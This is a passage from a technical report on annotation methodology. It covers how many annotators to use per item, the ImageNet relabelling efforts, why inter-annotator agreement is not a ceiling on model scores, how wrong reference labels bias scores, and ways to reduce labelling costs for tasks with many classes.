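With accuracy as the metric, the best number of annotators rose from 1 with two classes to 80 with twelve. This is probably because every added class got some of the simulated votes, which shrank the lead of the most popular class, and a smaller lead takes more votes to detect. On a real list of topics, most classes would get no votes for a given message, so adding classes may not shrink the lead.

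In the same simulations, however, the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy was narrowest with one or two annotators per item, whatever the number of classes. The best values of n in the table can also be impractical. With twelve classes, 1,000 judgements at 80 per item cover only twelve items, and 250 judgements at 240 per item cover one. One item can separate the simulated models because B is worse on every item, but a real test with one message could not be used to judge a model on other messages.

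The twelve-class results are also based on little real data. The only real dataset with twelve classes had 2,000 tweets about jobs, each labeled by five annotators, and the researchers used it to simulate groups of up to 500 annotators.

#### When the same people label many items

These simulations treat every answer as coming from a new person, but real annotators label many items and bring the same habits to each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real answers and kept track of who gave them. In their toxicity data, the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the number of judgements needed to compare models from 500 to 2,500 when the metric was accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 when it was mean absolute error.

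The best number of annotators also depends on how researchers simulate the data. For accuracy on the smaller DICES dataset, *Forest vs Tree* arrived at one annotator per item and 1,000 judgements in total. Resampling the real answers gave 40 annotators per item and 5,000 judgements.

### Relabelling ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and its validation set of 50,000 images is one of the most widely used tests of image recognition. Each image has one original label, usually based on the search term that retrieved it, even if the image shows objects from several classes. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, which are all ImageNet classes.

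#### Repeating a vote of five

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find probable label errors in ten datasets, including ImageNet. Five crowdworkers reviewed each suspect item and chose the original label, the algorithm's suggested label, both or neither. The researchers kept the original label if at least three workers chose it alone. They estimated that about 6% of the ImageNet labels were wrong.

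Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, repeated the vote on nine of the datasets with five new workers per item. They compared the two rounds on whether the majority confirmed the original label. The table shows four of the nine datasets. Its fourth column gives Krippendorff's alpha between the majority verdicts of the two rounds, and its last column gives the alpha between two further rounds, which used better-qualified workers and a sample of 100 items per dataset.

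| Dataset | Classes (K) | Same verdict in both rounds | Alpha | Alpha, better-qualified workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 59.0% | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 100 | 79.9% | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Caltech-256 images | 256 | 87.2% | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet images | 1,000 | 71.8% | 0.44 | 0.44 |

These rates give a rough idea of how often a vote of five annotators would differ from the vote of a large group. If that happens with probability e on an item, where e is at most one half, the votes of two separate groups of five disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which lies between e and 2e. The average of e across items is therefore between half the observed disagreement rate and the full rate, which is 10% to 20% for CIFAR-100 and 14% to 28% for ImageNet.

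Those figures apply only to items that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious, and a random sample would give more stable verdicts. The ImageNet figure is the least certain, because alpha between individual workers fell from 0.47 in the first round to 0.22 in the second, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully reproduce the original conditions.

The dataset with two classes had the least stable verdicts. This isn't evidence that long lists are easier, because workers always judged just two labels and never had to search through 100 or 1,000 classes. Using better-qualified workers helped a great deal on some datasets but hardly at all on ImageNet.

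#### How many images have several correct labels

Other projects searched for all the correct labels instead of only checking the original one. Their results for the same collection differ widely. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures in the first four rows below, which are for earlier projects. The fifth row is from a 2020 study by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, as reported in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024). The sixth is from *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which describes a partial relabelling by the group that produced the last row.

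| Project | Images with several correct labels |
|---|---|
| Label Errors (Northcutt and colleagues) | 11.0% |
| ReaL, covering the full validation set | 14.9% |
| Multilabel annotations | 18.3% |
| ImageNetMultiLabel, on a selected subset | 21.6% |
| Shankar and colleagues, on 1,000 random images | 30.0% |
| Partial relabelling of 625 classes, 2026 | about 40% |
| ReImageNet, covering the full validation set, 2026 | 33.3% |

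The share depends on what annotators count as worth labelling. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object from the 1,000 classes. They stopped because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. Their final rule covers objects that stand out when someone first views the image. The team thinks its early, more exhaustive approach explains why its figure is well above those of the first four projects.

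#### The 2026 relabelling

ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026, relies on seven trained annotators rather than crowd votes. They worked through groups of related classes so that they didn't have to keep all 1,000 in mind. Before labelling a group, they looked through its images, wrote down what each class meant and settled unclear cases with the researchers. Software suggested up to 20 classes for each image and showed example pictures of them. The annotators also drew a box around each object they labelled. The annotators are still checking the results against the final guidelines, but the researchers expect only minor changes.

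About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those for the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Of the 16,666 images with several correct labels, 92% had an original label that was correct but incomplete. For almost a third of the validation set, a model could therefore name something in the picture and still get no credit under the original labels.

More votes from the crowd would not have corrected all the errors. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to non-experts, so most crowdworkers could easily make this mistake. The researchers identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for such fine distinctions.

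Trained annotators made mistakes too. When they took a second look at a set of difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted or added its answer in about half the cases. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together do better than either alone. They also warn that the software's suggestions may influence annotators, who could overlook a class it never proposes.

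### From a few classes to thirty

The datasets with dozens of annotators per item have few classes. ChaosNLI and the DICES analyses used two or three, and CIFAR-10H has ten. Each annotator also gave a single answer to each question, so these studies can't show how many people it takes to find every correct label in a multi-label task. The ImageNet projects covered 1,000 classes but didn't collect dozens of independent answers per image.

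Whether the numbers apply to thirty topics depends on how many topics people would seriously consider for each message. If a large group would divide equally among three topics, the shares from ten annotators would differ from the group's by an average total variation distance of 0.18. If the group would divide equally among all thirty, the average distance would be 0.71, and reducing it to 0.18 would take about 140 annotators.

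Real messages are probably much closer to the first case. If everyone rules out the same 27 topics, those topics receive no votes and add no error, so a list of thirty needs no more annotators than a list of three. But the plausible topics would differ from message to message, and a team can't identify them from two or three votes each. To find out how many topics attract votes on a typical message, the team could have a few dozen people label a small random sample before choosing n for the rest.

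## Whether annotator agreement limits a model's score

Researchers often call agreement between annotators the upper limit, or ceiling, for a model's score. They may mean any of three claims:

- A model can't agree with annotators more than they agree with one another.
- A perfect model can't score higher than the share of reference labels that are right.
- Errors in the training labels limit what a model can learn.

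Agreement between annotators does not limit a model's score. Errors in the reference labels do limit the score of a perfect model, but an imperfect model can score higher by making the same mistakes as the annotators. Whether label errors limit what a model learns depends mostly on whether they follow a pattern.

### Agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

In the earlier example with ten classes, two annotators who are each right 70% of the time agree on 50% of the messages. A model that is always right agrees with each of them on 70%. The annotators usually disagree when either is wrong, but the model disagrees with an annotator only when that annotator is wrong.

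Suppose a model is right with probability m, and its errors, like the annotators', are independent and evenly spread. Then

(model's agreement with an annotator) − (annotators' agreement with each other) = (m − a) × margin

The margin is 0.67 here, so a model that is right 75% of the time agrees with each annotator on 53% of the messages. Under these assumptions, any model that is more accurate than the annotators agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. A model that only matches the annotators' agreement with each other is about as accurate as one annotator and can still improve.

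Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that annotator agreement limits a model's score. They quote six papers that make the claim, none of which cites a source. A literature search service then looked for counterexamples. Out of about 100 papers, it found six that described 20 systems scoring above annotator agreement, on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes. The median score of these systems was 0.84, and the median agreement was 0.75.

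These papers don't show how often models exceed annotator agreement, because they were chosen as cases where that happened. Some of the comparisons are also imprecise, since F1 and kappa are on the same scale only when chance agreement is close to zero. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results are not flukes because score and agreement were strongly correlated across the 20 systems (0.81). But the selection alone could produce such a correlation, because where agreement was 0.90, only systems that scored above 0.90 were included. Still, a few sound counterexamples are enough to show that agreement isn't a strict limit on a model's score. In a competition on clinical timelines, some systems even scored higher than the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

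Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim with simulations. Two artificial annotators sorted items into two classes according to a single number, and labelled inconsistently when that number was near the middle. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The annotators' F1 with each other averaged 0.58, while a simple model trained on their labels had an F1 of 0.67 with them. Kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator.

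The model did better because it always chose the more likely class, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one. Both annotators followed the same rule, so a model can also agree with a person more often than that person would agree with their own earlier labels.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their thresholds differed, how randomly the model answered and how much the annotators relied on information that the model lacked. The model's score exceeded annotator agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of them it also answered partly at random. A model that labels chatbot messages could lack such information if it sees only the first message and the annotators read the whole conversation. Differences between the annotators' thresholds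 helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

All these simulations had two classes. Richie and colleagues expect the same result with more classes, and the formula above supports this. For annotators who are right 70% of the time, a perfect model's advantage is 12 percentage points with two classes and 20 with ten.

Language models used as judges have produced similar results. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people judged whether 60 model responses complied with rules that OpenAI had published for its models. Each person's average kappa with the model judges was at least as high as their average kappa with the other two people, but the sample was small and all the kappas were low.

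The claim still appears in recent work. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) describes human annotations as a "clear upper bound", and its models did agree with people much less than people agreed with one another. But this result doesn't show that a better model must also fall short of human agreement.

The claim may persist partly because agreement does help predict scores. Richie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between agreement and scores across repeated simulations. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a language model matched people's ratings of chatbot replies more often when the five annotators agreed more. *SemClinBr*, which describes a collection of Portuguese clinical notes, quotes an earlier team's view that agreement indicates how hard a task is but doesn't set an upper bound on scores.

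### How wrong reference labels change a score

In the earlier example with ten classes, the majority label of three annotators, with ties broken at random, was right for 84% of the messages. A perfect model's answers differ from every wrong reference label, so the model scores 84%.

An imperfect model's score also depends on whether its mistakes are on the same messages as the wrong reference labels. The table gives the score when the two kinds of error are independent, when they overlap as little as possible, and when the model matches as many wrong reference labels as its accuracy allows.

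| Model's true accuracy | Score, independent errors | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 64% | 96% |
| 84% | 71% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 76% | 74% | 94% |
| 95% | 80% | 79% | 89% |
| 100% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates similar best and worst cases for diagnostic models scored against a language model's labels.

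If errors are independent, wrong reference labels lower every score in the table but don't change the order of the models. They also make models harder to tell apart, because the 5-point gap between true accuracies of 90% and 95% shrinks to about 4 points. If both models label the same messages and err independently of each other, the team needs about 28% more messages to detect the difference. Adding messages makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove their downward bias.

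A team can correct the bias if it knows how often people accept right and wrong answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for people who mark each of a model's answers as right or wrong. If they accept a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

observed score = s × m + f × (1 − m)

m = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

For example, suppose people accept 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. They would underrate a model that is right 90% of the time, giving it a score of 87%, and overrate one that is right 60% of the time, giving it 63%. With s = 0.84 and f = 0.16/9, the same formula recovers the 90% in the table from the score of 76%. Here f is the probability that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong reference label. If the model shares the annotators' mistakes, f is higher, and using the lower value makes the model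 look more accurate than it is.

Some recent papers estimate the accuracy of their own reference labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, recorded two sources for each label. In a check of 197 clips, labels were right 99.3% of the time when the sources agreed and 93.5% when they didn't. Weighting these figures by how often the sources agreed gives an overall label accuracy of 97.1%. The best model scored 86.1%, so wrong labels were not the main cause of its errors. However, the estimate depends on the judgments of one listener, who had made at least three mistakes.

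Wrong labels matter more when a model's score is near the maximum. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) used a language model's answers as reference labels, and a second model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of them. The paper therefore treats any score within 3.5 points of the maximum as indistinguishable from perfect.

In a multi-label task, the limit depends heavily on the scoring metric. In the earlier example with thirty classes and three true labels per message, a vote of three annotators produced exactly the right set for 26% of the messages. A perfect model would therefore score only 26% on exact match, but 96% on Hamming agreement, which also counts it as agreement when the model and the vote both leave out a class.

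### When a model shares the annotators' mistakes

Suppose again that 16% of the reference labels are wrong. Half of these are business letters that the annotators called "editing", and the rest are random slips. A model that also calls those letters "editing" but makes no other mistakes is right on 92% of the messages and also scores 92%. The perfect model scores 84%, so the team would choose the worse model.

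A model can pick up such mistakes by training on labels from the same annotators. It can also influence annotators if they see its suggestions before they decide. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared reference labels made with and without such suggestions, in a task with 20 labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority vote of five unassisted people. Its F1 for one label, about trust and relationships in community organisations, rose from 0.28 to 0.82 when the reference labels came from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions may have reminded people of a label they had overlooked, but we can't tell from a score against those labels how much of the rise was real.

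Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human raters had a kappa of 0.17. Five language models had kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 with one of those raters, a professional annotation team. The models therefore matched or exceeded the agreement between the humans without being reliable. Two of the newest models, from different companies, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. If one of these two models produced the reference labels, the other would score far better than any person, whether or not the two were right.

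*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the recent relabelling of ImageNet to measure how wrong labels affect real scores. It covers ImageNet-Hard, a test made of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. For 32% of the test images that came from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers was correct. Choosing images that models get wrong tends to collect wrong labels, because a model that classifies a mislabelled image correctly is still marked wrong.

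Guo then rescored 103 models on the images that contain an ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that the new annotators had found. The best model was right on 26% of the images where it had been marked wrong under the old labels. But it lost 13% of its earlier successes, because the classes it had named were not in the picture. These corrections nearly cancelled out, so its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The ranking also changed little, with models in the top ten moving by at most two places. A model's total score can therefore stay about the same even when many of its individual answers were marked incorrectly.

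#### Items on which all annotators agree

Testing only on items that annotators agree about removes some of the wrong labels, but not all. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, divide items into easy ones, on which annotators always agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator picks a label at random, as if tossing a coin. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with two equally common classes, so that kappa is 0.80. Coin tosses match half the time, so the 100 disagreements suggest about 100 chance agreements among the 900, or 11%. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate with 95% confidence that the share is at most 13.8%. If each hard item has a correct answer, about half of the labels agreed on by chance are wrong.

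To be 95% confident that at least 95% of the agreed items are easy, the team could tolerate only 33 disagreements, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93. But if five annotators all agree on 660 of the 1,000 items, the unanimous labels meet the same standard, even though kappa may be only about 0.64.

With more classes, the number of chance agreements depends on how many classes annotators hesitate between. If they chose at random among ten classes on hard items, 100 disagreements would imply only about 11 chance agreements. If they always hesitated between two similar classes, 100 disagreements would imply about 100 chance agreements, even if there were thirty classes in total.

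Chance agreements can also produce false differences between models. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that if 125 of 900 test items are chance agreements, two equally good models could differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points. They use a very cautious inequality, but the usual normal approximation still gives about 16 answers, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

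### Learning from noisy labels

A model can become more accurate than its training labels if their errors are random, despite the common view, stated in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), that the reliability of labels constrains what models can learn from them. This is possible because the labels of similar messages work like votes on a single message. If 70% of the messages about health have the right label and the errors are spread over nine other topics, the model can learn to answer "health" for all of them.

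Errors that follow a pattern, such as calling most business letters "editing", don't average out in this way. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman expect many real errors to follow patterns, because hard items probably resemble one another. They cite a study in which a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator than with another.

#### Agreement as a stopping point

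Agreement may still be a useful sign that more labelling won't help much. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) studied 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages that people had labelled negative, neutral or positive. For each language, they retrained a classifier after every 10,000 tweets and compared its Krippendorff's alpha with the alpha between annotators.

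| Language | Tweets labelled | Classifier's best alpha | Alpha between annotators | Best result reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 223,574 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 150,000 tweets |
| Slovenian | 133,935 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 70,000 tweets |
| English | 103,034 | 0.516 | 0.613 | still improving |
| Bulgarian | 67,169 | 0.378 | 0.367 | 40,000 tweets |

Mozetič and colleagues regard annotator agreement as an approximate upper bound on a classifier's score. The Polish and Slovenian classifiers stopped improving just below it, and they conclude that further labelling wasn't worth the cost unless a new topic came up. But the Bulgarian classifier slightly exceeded agreement, as did one for tweets about shares. Mozetič and colleagues also advise against using agreement as a guide when alpha is below 0.4.

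The flat learning curves are better evidence of a limit than the closeness of the models' scores to annotator agreement. By the earlier formula, a model that matches annotator agreement is about as accurate as one annotator, and that alone would not stop it from improving. The six classifiers may have stopped improving because of their design, since all were older, fairly simple types. A team can stop labelling when more labels no longer improve its model, but it should try a different model before concluding that the labels limit its score.

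The Spanish data show how hard it is to judge what a model has learned when the test labels are as poor as the training labels. One annotator had labelled more than 95% of the tweets and was very inconsistent, with an alpha of 0.24 on tweets labelled twice. The classifier did barely better than chance and got worse as the data grew. Mozetič and colleagues may be right that such labels are useless for training, but the test labels came mostly from the same annotator, so even an excellent model would have scored badly.

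#### Estimating how much error is unavoidable

Some researchers try to calculate a ceiling on a model's score from the spread of annotators' answers. If the reference label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, a model does best by predicting the most popular class for each item. Its lowest possible error is then the share of annotators who would choose a different class.

A few votes per item give a poor estimate of that share. Suppose 60% of people would choose one class and 40% another. With three votes per item, the leading class gets 76% of the votes on average, so the lowest possible error appears to be 24% when it is really 40%.

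Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried several bias corrections for estimating the lowest possible error on GoEmotions, which has about three annotators per comment. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimates ranged from 0.20 to 0.39. A widely available classifier had an error of 0.39, so depending on the correction, it had either reached the limit or could still halve its error. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable for any model that predicts these annotators' labels from the same text. With four classes, the estimates fell to between 0.18 and 0.33, as expected, because merging classes removes some disagreements.

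### Scoring a model that outperforms its annotators

A team that doesn't know the correct labels can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than the people who labelled its test data. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) does this by comparing an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

Two annotators agree whenever both are right. If one annotator being right never makes the other less likely to be right, the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. The annotators' average accuracy is therefore at most about the square root of their average raw agreement. In the ten-class example, agreement of 50% gives a limit of 71%, close to the true accuracy of 70%. With two classes, the limit rises to 76% because annotators make the same mistake more often.

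A model's score against the reference labels is a lower limit on its true accuracy, provided that when a reference label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct class as any particular wrong one. If the score is above the upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. A model can fail this test and still be more accurate than the annotators. In the ten-class example with independent errors, a model needs a true accuracy of about 84% to reach the annotators' limit of 71%, so a better-than-annotator model that is right 80% of the time would fail.

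Xu and colleagues applied the test to models from 2020 and earlier. On SNLI, which has three classes, the annotators' limit was 88% and the best model scored 92%, which gave more than 99.9% confidence that the model was better. On film reviews with two classes, the limit was 94% and the best model scored 97%, but confidence was only 62% because the test set was much smaller. With five classes of film review, the best model scored 59%, below the limit of 66%.

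The requirement for the model's lower limit is the weak point, because a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes can violate it and pass without being better than they are. Xu and colleagues confirmed the requirement only on two artificial tasks, in which people judged the most common colour or shape in a picture. They recommend checking it on some items with known answers, and would prefer more annotators than classes, which would mean more than thirty people for thirty topics.

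*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes another approach for questions that no single person can answer. An expert in one field may not know which class is correct but can say that it isn't the one from their own field. If the class that the expert rules out is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, a model that is wrong will choose it with probability 1/(K − 1). The model's accuracy is therefore

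m = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of items on which the model chose the ruled-out class)

With thirty classes, a model that chose the ruled-out class on 0.5% of the items would have an estimated accuracy of 85.5%. The method requires no correct labels, but it is imprecise when there are many classes, because the formula multiplies any random error in the observed share, here by 29. For an equally precise estimate in this example, the team would need about 34 times as many labels that rule out a class as ordinary correct labels.

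## What reliable labels cost and how the cost can be cut

The cost of labelling with many classes depends heavily on how a team asks the questions. Suppose a team wants three annotators to label each of 10,000 chatbot messages from a list of thirty topics. It pays for 30,000 readings if the annotators read each message once and tick every topic that applies, but for 900,000 judgements if they answer a separate yes-or-no question about each topic.

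Wang and colleagues report that their crowdworkers took an average of 28 seconds to read an election post and answer five yes-or-no questions about it, and earned the equivalent of $15 an hour. The posts averaged 32 words, which take about 8 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, leaving about 4 seconds per question. The table applies these figures to the 10,000 messages and assumes that ticking topics on a menu also takes 28 seconds per message.

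| Design | Readings | Time per reading | Total hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick all that apply on a menu | 30,000 | 28 seconds | 233 | $3,500 |
| Thirty questions after one reading | 30,000 | 128 seconds | 1,067 | $16,000 |
| One question per reading | 900,000 | 12 seconds | 3,000 | $45,000 |

The total cost would be somewhat higher than the wages. Wang and colleagues put the cost of one worker labelling 1,000 posts at about $130, of which $117 is wages.

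The menu is cheapest, but annotators may overlook topics that a separate question would have made them consider. Asking one question per reading is hard to justify, because annotators read each message thirty times. For whole conversations of 300 words, this would cost about $296,000, while asking all thirty questions after one reading would cost $24,000. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) examines the same problem with video clips, which take even longer to watch, and recommends asking for several labels after a single viewing. Its method took 3.8 minutes, compared with 7.1 for the baseline.

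### Rare topics need large samples

A team usually tests agreement on a sample before it labels everything. If a topic applies to 1% of messages, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 20 examples of it, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

Twenty examples are too few to measure agreement precisely. Suppose that when one annotator ticks the topic, the other also ticks it 70% of the time. For a rare class, this share is close to kappa. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the team can't tell mediocre agreement from excellent. Narrowing the interval to 0.6–0.8 would take about 80 examples, which requires 8,000 messages.

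ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a help page for text-coding software, describes a formula that Krippendorff uses to plan such tests. For two annotators, a minimum acceptable alpha of α and a class with prevalence p, it can be written as

codings needed = 2z² × [(1 + α)(3 − α) / (4(1 − α) × p(1 − p)) − α]

where z is 1.65 for the usual 5% significance level. With α = 0.80, the formula gives 139 codings for four equally common classes, about 830 for thirty, and about 2,700 for a class with 1% prevalence.

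ATLAS.ti also gives a rule of thumb that there should be enough codings to expect five agreements by chance. This is impractical for rare topics. If two annotators each use a topic for 1% of messages, they agree on it by chance once in 10,000 messages on average, so they would each have to label 50,000.

Searching for examples is cheaper. Suppose a simple model flags 5% of the messages and finds 80% of those on the topic. Of the flagged messages, 16% are on topic, so 125 of them contain about 20 examples. But this sample lacks the examples the model missed, which are probably the less obvious ones. Kappa from this sample also doesn't apply to the full set, where the topic is much rarer. The team should therefore label some unflagged messages too and weight the two groups by their sizes in the full set.

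### Asking about groups of classes first

Most of the 900,000 answers would be "no", and one broad question can sometimes replace many specific ones. If a message has nothing to do with money, the annotator doesn't need separate questions about tax, insurance and pensions.

*Scalable Multi-label Annotation* (Deng, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea with 200 kinds of object in 20,000 images. The researchers arranged the objects in a hierarchy and added 56 group questions, such as whether a picture shows an animal with hooves. A "no" to a question about s objects settles all s labels, but a "yes" settles none, so the expected number of labels settled is s times the share of images for which the answer is "no". Their algorithm divides this number by the time needed for a reliable answer and picks the question with the highest ratio.

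A narrower question can settle more labels per second of human time than a broader one. Asking about living organisms settled 24.8 labels on average in 7.9 seconds, while asking about mammals with claws or fingers settled 12.0 in 3.0 seconds. Group questions that required some thought, such as whether a picture showed school supplies, took up to three times as long as simple ones.

| Accuracy required of each answer | F1, every question asked | F1, groups first | Reduction in human time |
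|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.7 | 77.0 | 3.9 times |
| 90% | 60.2 | 60.7 | 6.2 times |
| 85% | 59.1 | 60.5 | 6.1 times |

Deng and colleagues report a sixfold saving in their summary, but it comes with a much lower F1 than the fourfold saving. More than 99% of the labels were correct in every condition, mostly because so many objects are absent from any given picture. The researchers measured workers' speed and errors in real tasks but estimated the savings through simulations. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the competition's organisers used the method on real images.

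With thirty topics, the saving would be smaller. Suppose the team makes six groups of five topics, and an average message touches on 1.3 groups. Annotators then answer 6 + 1.3 × 5 = 12.5 questions instead of 30, and wages fall from $16,000 to about $7,250. However, a wrong "no" to a group question removes every topic in the group. If annotators recognise the right group 95% of the time, they never consider 5% of the true labels. The method also needs topics that form natural groups and messages that each touch on only a few groups.

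### Stopping when the votes agree

When two of three annotators have given the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the third can't change the majority. *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2013) extends this to any rule that requires T "yes" votes out of k. The team can stop after T "yes" votes or k − T + 1 "no" votes, and the result is the same as with all k votes.

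If a third annotator answers only when the first two disagree, and the first two agree on 97% of the individual decisions, each decision needs 2.03 answers on average instead of 3. The saving is smaller with a menu, because a third person has to read the message if the first two differ on any topic. In the earlier example with thirty classes, two annotators chose identical sets for 40% to 55% of the messages, so the team would need about 2.5 readings per message. The labels are the same as with three votes on everything, but the team learns less about agreement because it has third votes only for disputed items. It should therefore collect all three votes on a random sample.

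Bragg and colleagues saved much more by also choosing which questions to ask. Their system learns which labels tend to occur together, so that a "yes" for "actor" makes "person" more likely, and then asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. In live tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, its best version used less than 10% of the labour that an earlier system had needed to categorise items. The earlier system was easy to improve on, since it asked five workers about every label and then asked again about the labels that passed the first round.

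#### Adding a model's guess to the votes

A model's prediction can also count as evidence. In *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2018) asked paid workers and volunteer birdwatchers to sort 998 photographs into 69 species. For each photograph, their system combined an image model's probabilities with the human answers, weighted by each person's estimated skill. It stopped collecting answers when the estimated risk of a wrong label fell below 2%.

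This system matched the accuracy of a majority vote over all 14,691 labels with 5.4 times fewer labels, or roughly 3 per photograph instead of 15. The reduction came from the image model and the skill estimates as well as from stopping early. The simplest estimate of skill, one accuracy per worker, worked best at first because the average worker had given less than one label per species. A full table of each worker's confusions did better once the researchers set its starting values from a small sample with known answers.

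Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, extended the idea to 100 classes and about 126,000 images. They reached 80% accuracy with 0.35 human labels per image, so no person had looked at most of the images. A similar method without an image model needed 6.7 times as many labels. Accuracy levelled off at 87% with about one label per image.

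Liao and colleagues simulated their workers, basing the errors on 2,680 labels from real people. When they instead spread the errors evenly over the wrong classes, the method appeared to need far fewer labels than it did with realistic errors. Real people confuse particular classes, and a model that learns from their labels can pick up the same confusion. The estimated risk is then low even though the label is wrong, and the system stops collecting labels too early. Labels made this way are also a poor test for similar models, which may share the same confusions.

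### Specialists, training and fewer classes

A team can send only the disputed messages to a specialist instead of buying more votes for every message. In the table, annotators are again right 70% of the time on ten classes, with evenly spread errors, and the specialist is assumed to be right 95% of the time. Three annotator votes leave 19% of the messages without a majority.

| After three votes on 10,000 messages | Extra judgements | Accuracy |
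|---|---|---|
| Break ties at random | 0 | 84% |
| Two more annotators for every message | 20,000 | 95% |
| Two more annotators where there is no majority | 3,700 | 94% |
| One specialist where there is no majority | 1,900 | 96% |

Limiting the extra work to disputed messages gives nearly all the benefit at a small fraction of the cost. Whether a specialist is worthwhile depends on the price. A specialist who earns $60 an hour and spends 28 seconds per message would cost about $870, compared with about $430 for two more ordinary votes on the same messages.

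Neither option corrects a wrong majority, which is much more likely when classes are easy to confuse. If annotators call every business letter either "business letters" or "editing", three votes split between two labels always produce a majority, and the specialist never sees those messages. A specialist should therefore also check a random sample of the messages annotators agreed on. Van Horn and colleagues suggest sorting items by estimated risk for expert review, but they didn't measure how much this would save. One of the riskiest items in their data had a wrong reference label.

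#### Training and clearer rules

Better instructions can help more than extra votes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 political texts by hand, then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases and labelled the texts again. Krippendorff's alpha among the three rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Other annotators might improve less, because these three wrote the new rules themselves and had seen the texts before.

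In the simplest model with two equally common classes, this rise in alpha corresponds to individual accuracy increasing from 76% to 90%. Without the new rules, reaching about 90% would take five votes per text.

The cost of training is also mostly fixed. Training ten annotators for half a day at $15 an hour costs $600, whether they then label 1,000 messages or 100,000. In Bayerl and Paul's meta-analysis, intensive training was associated with much higher agreement.

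Annotators may learn to agree on a rule that doesn't measure what the team cares about. Nakamura and colleagues point out that telling everyone to answer "no" in unclear cases may raise agreement but make the labels less valid.

#### Merging classes

If annotators still can't separate two classes after training, the team can merge them. Wang and colleagues merged inflammatory rhetoric, derogatory speech and defamation into "hate speech" before anyone labelled a post. Each merger also removes a question from the yes-or-no design, so going from thirty topics to twenty would cut its cost by nearly a third.

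If a team merges classes and later needs the distinction, it has to label the merged items again. As a compromise, the team can keep the narrow classes but let annotators choose the broader one when they are unsure. Van Horn and colleagues designed their system to accept such answers, so someone who can't tell a snowy egret from a great egret can name the heron family. Similarly, an annotator who can't decide between "editing" and "business letters" could choose "writing", and the team would keep the narrower label wherever annotators could give one.

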